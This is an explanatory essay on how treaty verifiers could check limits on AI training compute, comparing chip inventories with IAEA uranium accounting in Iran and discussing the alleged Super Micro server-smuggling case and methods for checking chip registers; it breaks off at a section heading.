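# Counting AI chips or verifying computations: what an inventory can show about training runs

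## Counting chips and measuring computation

AI chips, or accelerators, such as the H100 from the American firm NVIDIA, are specialised data-centre processors that companies use to build and run large AI models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and only a handful of factories can make them. Proposals to limit dangerous AI development by law or treaty therefore tend to start with the hardware, and they need a way to check compliance. The verifier, who does the checking, might be an international agency or a rival government. The operator, who runs the chips and has to satisfy the verifier, might be an AI company, a cloud provider or a state responsible for both.

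Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and a verifier with access to the site can count them. But many of the proposed rules concern what the chips do. Training is the process that produces a model. Software feeds the model vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts, step by step, the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. The weights are stored in a file, which people can copy like any other. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question or write a program. An inspector cannot tell by looking at an H100 whether it was used for training or inference. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because the uranium they weigh is itself the dangerous material.

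### From chips to FLOP

The chips somebody holds, and their combined speed, are a stock: a quantity that exists at one moment. The computation those chips perform is a flow, which accumulates over a period. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip can perform them. One equation connects the stock to the flow:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

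*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud companies use this equation to report how much computation each customer consumed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, describes in its methods page, *Estimation*, how it uses the equation to estimate the total computation for published models whose developers did not disclose it.

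The peak rate is higher when the chip stores numbers in shorter formats. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, close to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the figure usually used in training estimates. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

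Together, 10,000 H100-class chips have a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, which over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) comes to roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who has counted the chips and read the manufacturer's data sheet knows the first two factors in the equation, but not utilisation and time, which depend on how the chips were used when the inspector was absent.

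Epoch's worked example illustrates the same point. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an older NVIDIA chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The calculation doesn't require the number of chips, because 25 chips running for 100 days and 2,500 chips running for one day give the same total. Epoch could make the estimate because OpenAI had disclosed chip use, in chip-days, for one named run.

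"Flow" has another meaning in this field. Cullen's (2022) forum post on historical precedents, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, uses "stock and flow accounting" for a system in which owners declare to regulators, in real time, who possesses which numbered chips, with penalties for undeclared transfers. Here "flow" means the movement of chips between owners, as in registers of cars or firearms. With a perfect ledger of transfers, a regulator could see who held every chip on every day, but not what the chips computed.

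### What a ceiling leaves open

The number of chips sets a maximum on the computation they can do in a given time. Ten thousand H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic can perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which would require 100% utilisation. An essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2020 that chips "can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second". That number depends on the arithmetic format, since switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak rate. A careful verifier would therefore calculate the maximum from the fastest format in which anyone can train.

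The usefulness of the maximum depends on how it compares with the limit a rule sets. Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. An operator with 100 H100s would need more than three years at full peak speed to break it, so a verifier who trusts the count and is sure the operator has no other chips needs to check little else. An operator with 10,000 H100s could break it in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the count shows only that a violation is possible.

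The example total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can also stand for very different activities. A standard approximation helps to show how different. Passing one token (a word or a fragment of one) through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up the weights. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the adjustments and costs twice as much again. So Epoch AI estimates the training computation of a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. On that basis, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pay for:

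- one training run of a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens;
- a thousand runs of a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens each;
- inference on 30 trillion tokens with the 500-billion-parameter model, and no training at all.

The inference would probably take the same chips longer than 90 days, because inference tends to achieve lower utilisation. The chips might also have done no AI work. NVIDIA also markets the H100 for genome sequencing, physics-style simulation and data analytics. Scientific work often needs 64-bit numbers, which the chip handles at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate, so 90 days of such work would use the same 21.6 million chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) but perform far fewer FLOP. The Asterisk essay, which favours a chip registry, concedes that a registry might show that somebody owns a great many chips when those chips are spread over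 many small projects.

Large AI companies do divide their chips in this way. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), reported figures imply that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

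These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the operations is probably higher. The sample is also only three companies. Even so, an outsider who estimated a flagship model's training computation by assuming that all of the company's chips were used for it would get a figure several times too high, and perhaps more than ten times too high.

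### Ownership caps and rules on use

How much this matters depends on the rule. An ownership cap limits how much computing power a party may hold, whatever the party does with it. A rule on use limits what anyone may compute, for example by banning training runs above a given number of FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald make the same distinction, treating total FLOP as the relevant measure for a threshold on training runs and FLOP/s as the relevant measure for a cap on the capacity available to a customer.

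Proposals for international agreements often contain both. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found numerical thresholds in four. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same limit on training but allows ten times the speed. The equation shows how much this changes the verifier's job. Hardware at Miotti's speed limit, which happens to equal the 10,000 chips of the example, would need almost eight years at 40% utilisation to reach the forbidden total. At Aguirre's limit it would need about 290 days. Under the tighter cap, counting chips goes a long way towards enforcing the limit on training. Under the looser one, somebody has to look at what the chips are doing. (If a speed limit applies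 to each site and not to each owner, several sites could share one run, and the comfort of the eight years disappears.)

An ownership cap also requires different evidence from a rule about use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier can ask for declarations of who owns what and then check that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. The verifier doesn't have to examine claims about use, because the cap applies regardless of use. This is a real advantage, because a declaration of use contains a company's most valuable secrets, including its weights, training data and code, while a declaration of ownership contains little more than the location and size of its data centres. The drawback is that the cap restricts a hospital's protein models as much as the training run that worried the negotiators.

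"Hold" also has to cover chips that a company controls but does not own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. A register of owners would have listed nearly all of that under other companies' names. Baker and colleagues therefore define a cluster as chips under the control of a single entity, even if they sit in many locations. That definition is sensible, but control depends on contracts and access rights, which an inspector does not learn from a physical inspection of the chips.

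A rule on use therefore requires someone to produce records of use. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud provider would compile allocation logs and billing records for each customer and report total FLOP twice a year. Where the provider could not measure utilisation, it would multiply the billed chip-hours by a default value. A customer could evade this by spreading work over several providers, so the providers would have to share information. The scheme also depends on the provider's honesty, which an international verifier could not assume when dealing with a hostile state.

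### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker and colleagues tried to list everything a verifier must confirm before concluding that an operator, whom they call the "Prover", has made no forbidden large-scale use of AI chips. By large-scale they mean computation that thousands of high-end chips could do over multiple months. They started with the distinction the International Atomic Energy Agency uses between correct and complete declarations, then subdivided each category.

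| Subgoal | What the verifier confirms | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The operator really did the training, inference or other work it declared | Flow |
| 1.B | The declared work complies with the rules | Flow, including its content |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared | Flow, measured against a known stock |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Stock |

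A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP involves all four subgoals. The operator could declare a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as only 5 × 10^24 (1.A). It could honestly declare a run over the limit and hope that nobody checks it against the rule (1.B). It could declare a permitted run on half its chips, claim that the other half are idle, and train something else on them (2.A). Or it could do the forbidden training at a site the verifier doesn't know about (2.B). For some rules, such as one that keeps certain biological data out of training sets, subgoal 1.B doesn't involve quantities.

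Some rules need only part of the list. An ownership cap needs only 2.B, and 1.A is enough for a rule that a company must serve customers the model it says it is serving. A ban on some kind of training becomes easier to check if the verifier can first exclude chips that were doing something else, such as those in small fixed groups that are impractical for training.

Where a rule does need all four subgoals, verification is only as strong as its weakest check, because a rational cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore adds little if hidden ones are easy to build. The cheat could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips so that each part falls below the level that triggers the verifier's check. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the trigger for each subgoal at half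 the level that counts as a violation overall.

Subgoal 2.A combines the stock of chips with the flow of computation. The verifier multiplies the number of chips at a known site by the hours in the period, then checks whether the declared work accounts for the total. The verifier needs an inventory to calculate that total, and the check covers only the chips in the inventory. Technical work on monitoring tends to take the inventory as given. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on checking the data that enters and leaves a cluster, adopts this framework and excludes 2.B entirely.

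Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Satellite searches reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the 10,000-chip example, but the one classifier they cite missed every smaller site in its sample. They add that an operator actively hiding chips might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. The missing million are presumably scattered among many small owners, most with nothing to hide. If one operator secretly gathered them and ran them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would yield about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times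 the total in the example and more than any of the four proposals would permit.

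## Iran's centrifuges: what nuclear inspectors count

Baker and colleagues took the starting point for their list from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites to confirm that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency calls this work safeguards. Safeguards are often described as tracking a stock: inspectors know how much material a country has and raise the alarm if some goes missing. If that were all they involved, a chip registry could do much the same job for AI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a good test of this description, because its text sets out in detail what the inspectors would count, weigh and watch.

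### The material balance

The IAEA keeps an account, in kilograms, for each part of a nuclear site. At the end of a period, often a year, it works out:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books. For the closing stock, the operator's staff measure everything on site and send the IAEA an itemised list of type, quantity, location and form, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Inspectors then check the list against what they find.

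A plant that starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,500 kg should end it with 10,500 kg. If staff find 10,480 kg, 20 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the uranium, or the difference may come from residue in the pipes and small weighing errors. The IAEA therefore applies a statistical test to the difference. Its safeguards glossary sets the chance of a false alarm low, generally around 1%, and in return the agency must accept some chance of missing a real diversion.

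The equation works because moving or enriching uranium doesn't create or destroy it. Enrichment only sorts the atoms into two streams, product and waste. (Reactors do turn some uranium into other elements, which accountants record as a loss.) An operator who enriches uranium in secret has to take it from somewhere and put both streams somewhere, so somebody's account will no longer balance unless the uranium was never recorded.

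A verifier could draw up the same balance for chips. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and ships 200 should hold 10,300. If the verifier finds 10,300, no chips are missing, and this result is more certain than for uranium because nobody has to weigh anything. But the balance would be zero whether the chips had spent the year idle or on a forbidden training run, because computation leaves no stock to measure at the end of the year.

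Both balances can be fooled if two sites lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at the same time to prevent this. A crate of chips would be easier to move between sites than a cylinder of uranium.

### Machines, time and enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so engineers connect hundreds of them in cascades, each stage feeding the next. The measure of the total effort is the separative work unit:

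separative work = number of centrifuges × work rate per machine × time

This has the same form as the equation for FLOP, so a count of centrifuges, like a count of chips, gives only a maximum.

The text that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed did not leave the matter to a count.

| What the agreement covered | Limit or measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of an early model, the IR-1, all at the Natanz site | 10 years |
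| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium in stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows (centrifuge parts) | Inspectors count and number them | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors monitor production and delivery | 25 years |

The limits on machines and uranium cap how much Iran can have, while the 3.67% limit restricts how it uses its centrifuges, which can enrich uranium well beyond that level. To check the enrichment limit, the IAEA could install instruments that measure enrichment continuously at the plant, and its inspectors could visit Natanz every day. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, before the agreement took effect in January 2016. They went into a continuously monitored storage hall, and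 Iran could take one out only to replace a machine that the IAEA had confirmed was broken.

A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon, a "significant quantity", is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90%. A standard formula gives the separative work needed to make it. Each stream of uranium counts according to its mass and a value V, which depends on x, the fraction of uranium-235 in the stream:

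separative work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Producing enough enriched uranium for one weapon takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of separative work, if 0.3% uranium-235 is left in the waste. An IR-1 performs perhaps one unit a year, which is towards the upper end of public estimates, so the 5,060 permitted machines would need about 13 months. Iran could have shortened this to ten and a half months by starting with its permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains 203 kg of uranium that had already received about 940 units of work. With slower machines, the time would rise back towards a year, which is roughly what American officials promised when they defended the deal.

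Enriched uranium embodies work that centrifuges have already done, so a cap on centrifuges means little without a cap on the stockpile. By June 2025, long after the limits had broken down, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. ThePrint reported that this would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further. Going from 60% to 90% for a single weapon takes only about 60 units of work if the waste stays at 20%. The same 5,060 machines could do that in under a week, not counting the time to reconnect them.

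A saved model stores earlier computation in the same way. Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and a developer has a saved copy of a model already trained with 9 × 10^24. The 10,000 chips of the running example, at 40% utilisation, would pass the limit in less than three days. A verifier who didn't know about the saved copy would see a three-day run and think it harmless.

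### What past work leaves behind

Chips, like uranium, are physical, come from a small number of plants, and can't be duplicated by copying a file, so a register of transfers suits both equally well. But a sample of uranium reveals how far it has been enriched, while a chip carries no comparable trace of how much it has been used.

A chip is much closer to a centrifuge, because both are machines that do work over time, but they differ in what they produce. A centrifuge plant that has run for a year has filled some cylinders with enriched uranium and others with depleted waste. Inspectors can weigh and sample the cylinders and compare the totals with the natural uranium that went in. Traces of uranium also settle on equipment and floors, and inspectors wipe surfaces to collect them.

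A chip that has spent a year on training leaves a file of weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, that file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The operator can send it abroad, keep six copies or delete it, and no account of anything physical will fail to balance. An inspector who does get hold of the file can read off the number of parameters, but not the number of tokens the model processed, so the file alone doesn't reveal the FLOP that went into it. (One proposal tries to get round this by sampling weights from chips while the training is still going on.)

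Some centrifuges covered by the agreement leave almost as little behind. Iran could continue to test advanced models, but only in ways that accumulated no enriched uranium. For two of them, the IR-6 and IR-8, it had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. Such a cascade can run all year and return the uranium to its original mixture. The uranium balance does not help inspectors judge how much work those machines did, so the negotiators instead limited their type, number and location and had the IAEA verify the pipework.

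Delayed access would also be a bigger problem for inspectors of AI chips than for nuclear inspectors. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, the agreement gave Iran 14 days to settle the matter with the agency, then allowed up to seven days for consultation among the parties and three more for Iran to comply. Removing every trace of uranium from a building in 24 days is difficult, but a developer could delete a model in minutes and be using the chips to serve ordinary customers by the end of the first day.

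### After the monitoring stopped

The agreement worked as intended for about three years. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments one by one. Two later steps mattered more for the inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether in February 2021, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access to information and places. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the agreement.

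Inspectors still had access to the main enrichment plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement. They visited all three in the weeks before the war of June 2025, found 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, and continued to measure the uranium. But they no longer saw the workshops that made centrifuges, so they could count the machines installed in declared halls but did not know how many others existed. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", and it has concluded that it can never restore this knowledge for centrifuges and their parts. A later count would cover the machines that Iran chose to show, and inspectors could not prove that the list was complete because the production records would have a gap of several years.

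The accounting of nuclear material stopped as well after Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency's last estimate puts Iran's enriched uranium on that day at 9,874.9 kg. Even this figure is partly inferred. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, and it estimated recent changes to the stock partly from how the plants' centrifuges had operated in the past.

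The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so a check was overdue by the end of July 2025 and has still not taken place. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated 4 June 2026, the agency wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. It had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the images did not show what the vehicles carried. The agency could not give a figure for centrifuges either. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* adds that some centrifuges probably survived the strikes.

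The situation had not improved by November 2026. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Since the war began, inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA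 to let inspections resume* (2026).

Both kinds of count became outdated, though not to the same degree. The uranium still exists, as metal, gas, oxide or rubble. If inspectors return, they can weigh what they find and compare it with the estimate for June 2025, which would give them a basis for argument. The comparison won't be complete, because the agency also lost track of ore concentrate after 2021 and Iran might have enriched uranium that was never in the accounts.

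A verifier who lost access to a data centre for a year would be in a worse position. The verifier might return to find all 10,000 chips there with matching serial numbers, but the inventory wouldn't show whether the chips had stood idle or performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The verifier would have to look for other records, such as power data or logs, and trust that the operator hadn't altered them.

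### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear inspection. Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Specialised chips are a comparable bottleneck for large-scale AI training. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear agreement, though earlier and weaker systems missed a good deal. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections because inspectors at the time concentrated on declared sites. Governments then strengthened the rules.

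The word "known" matters there, since a violation that nobody discovered wouldn't be in the record. Iran also shows that a strong system can become weak when the inspected state withdraws its consent, although the agency noticed the withdrawal at once and reported it. More importantly for AI, the verification that Baker thinks manageable relies on mechanisms built into the chips, and on inspections to confirm that those mechanisms are present and intact. Baker says it would need substantial preparation, including ways of checking chips without exposing their users' secrets. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a system that monitors how chips are used, and offers little support for one that only keeps a register of them.

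Krawec takes a more piecemeal approach and asks whether each of 24 IAEA tools could be applied to AI. Krawec attributes the agency's strength to comparing what states declare with what inspectors measure and with outside information such as news reports and trade data. That lesson transfers easily to AI. The counterpart of the itemised uranium list would be a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware, covering chips, memory, networking and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. Even with such a body, the inventory would be less informative than the uranium list, because hardware does not change with use as uranium does.

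AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, other countries may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

The smuggling is a weaker objection than it seems. Enriched uranium is hard to obtain mainly because enriching it is hard, so chips should be compared with centrifuges, which have also escaped export controls. Iran's IR-1 descends from a design that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's network sold abroad. Inspectors could still count the machines once Iran had agreed to let them. The commentary is mostly about denying technology to countries that want it, while a treaty verifier checks parties that have accepted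 a limit.

The point about algorithms is much harder to answer, because no physical constant links FLOP to what a model can do. Physics fixes the separative work needed for a kilogram of 90% uranium, so 5,400 units will produce the same 28 kg in 2040. But as training methods improve, a limit of 10^25 FLOP permits increasingly capable models, and a cap on chips that once kept everyone below some dangerous level stops doing so. Negotiators would have to keep lowering both limits, which the parties to the Iran agreement never had to consider for uranium.

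Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accept the parallel between centrifuges and AI chips but think it breaks down afterwards. They argue that governments can do very little to stop a model spreading once its developer has released it openly. This is right, and it limits what any check on training can achieve. The check has to work before the weights exist, because there will be no second chance to intervene, as there is with a stockpile of uranium.

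Their other objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use and AI has none. In enrichment, however, the line is partly a matter of agreement. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, and the 3.67% enrichment limit is a number negotiators chose, not a physical threshold. They could choose a limit in FLOP the same way. The Iranian limit was enforceable because an instrument at the plant could measure the uranium's enrichment and show whether it exceeded the limit. A verifier in a data centre has no single instrument of that kind.

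## Dummy servers and chip registers: what an inventory proves

A criminal case in New York suggests that a count of chips can be wrong, and that counting more carefully would not always help, even though counting should be easier than measuring what the chips compute. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men associated with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, with conspiring to smuggle such servers to China. According to the indictment, the men prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with replica servers.

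### The Super Micro case

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. It says the company's shippers repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent large quantities on to China without the licence required by U.S. law, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. An eight-chip H100 server costs very roughly $400,000, so that would be about 10,000 chips, as many as in the running example.

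The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones, in order to satisfy Super Micro's own compliance staff. Some of the replicas were used again in an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspection, one defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

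Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will not start before March 2027 (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the third man charged, has not yet appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and in August the company reported that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). The account above therefore remains an allegation, at least as it concerns Liaw and Chang.

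If the allegation is right, the scheme relied on labels that didn't match the machines they were attached to. An inspector could have counted the servers, checked every label against the sales records and found no discrepancy, even though the chips were in China.

### What a register would record

A chip register identifies each chip by the number its manufacturer gives it. Asterisk notes that makers of advanced chips already mark them with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. Stickers on servers and boxes, the kind removed with a hair dryer, are much easier to take off. The register would link each number to an owner and, if its purpose is to enforce export controls, to a location. The owner would report when a chip is sold, moved, broken or taken out of service.

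American officials have nothing this complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many it still has. Only operators in one approval scheme for data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

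Transfers are the hardest part of a chip register to keep up to date. NVIDIA sells some chips directly, but many pass through a server builder, a distributor and one of numerous small resellers before they reach a data centre. Under current rules, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the chips. The register would need an entry for every sale, including sales between two foreign firms, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government and re-exporter would cooperate.

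Retired chips leave a smaller gap in an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is rough. At that rate, some 90,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI estimates exist would be retired each year, and an owner could easily report working chips as broken. A verifier could prevent this by making owners hand in the broken chips.

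### Checking the register

**Site inspections.** An inspector picks serial numbers from the register and asks to see those chips. The sample can be small if the inspector chooses it at random:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 30 will reveal at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. If only 100 are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for similar confidence. These figures hold only if the inspector can recognise a missing chip, which replicas are meant to prevent. Checking more chips doesn't help if every false server carries a genuine number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to examine labels for tampering, check the credentials of the people who show them round, and test whether the equipment works.

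Advance notice also makes an inventory easier to fake. The replicas in the indictment needed unpacking, relabelling and repacking, which the defendants could do because they knew an inspection was coming. An operator with enough notice could also borrow real chips from another site.

**Random return requests.** Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau draw serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, which saves the inspectors a journey. Meeting the deadline shows only that the chip was within 48 hours' reach, though it is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler might manage to produce one chip in time, but producing fifty at once would be much harder.

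**Signal delay.** A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 km away. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

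A fast reply limits how far away the chip can be, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because an operator can delay the reply or send it by an indirect route. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private high-speed lines can make a distant chip look closer. This works if the verifier converts delay into distance using the slower speeds typical of the public internet. A verifier who assumed the speed of light in a vacuum would avoid this problem, but the search radius would be 50% larger than the one for fibre. Neither calculation helps if someone has taken control of the server that measures the delay.

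Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. But the method works only if a chip is switched on and connected, so servers that are supposedly in storage, like those in the Super Micro case, would not respond. A verifier could still visit if a server fails to respond for a long time, since few honest buyers leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in storage.

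Researchers disagree about which methods are good enough. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described his team's assessment to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team considered inspections on site, by post and by video, inventory software, and ways of locating chips electronically. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four of its criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate return requests as highly effective, though they concede that an owner might send a different chip with a copied number. The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. This supports both groups' recommendation to use signals for routine checks and save inspectors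 for suspicious cases.

### A calculation as a test of the chip

An inspector can best detect a replica server by switching it on and making it compute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key. An inspector could also give the server a large calculation. An H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations per second, so a one-minute test could involve up to 6 × 10^16 FLOP per chip. A replica would produce nothing, and an older chip with a false label would take too long. The inspector would have to disconnect the server from the network first, because otherwise a machine elsewhere could supply the answers. If every server in the alleged warehouse was a replica, testing any one of them would have been enough to expose the deception.

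By briefly measuring computation, the one-minute test makes the chip count more reliable, because it confirms that the chips exist and run at roughly the rate on the data sheet. But one minute is about two-millionths of a year, and a chip that passes could have been used for anything during the rest of it.

| Check | Existence and identity | Place | Working order | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
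| Reading serial numbers on site | Yes, unless someone has copied the labels | Yes, on the day | No | No |
| Site visit with a calculation and a signed reply | Yes, for the chips tested | Yes, on the day | Yes | No |
| Random return request | Yes, if staff test the chip itself | Within reach of the deadline | Only if staff switch it on | No |
| Signal delay | Yes, while the key stays secret | A maximum distance from the server | Enough to reply | No |

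Even weekly inspections would not change anything in the last column. To learn how the chips were used, inspectors would need other evidence, such as traces of training in the memory of randomly sampled chips.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

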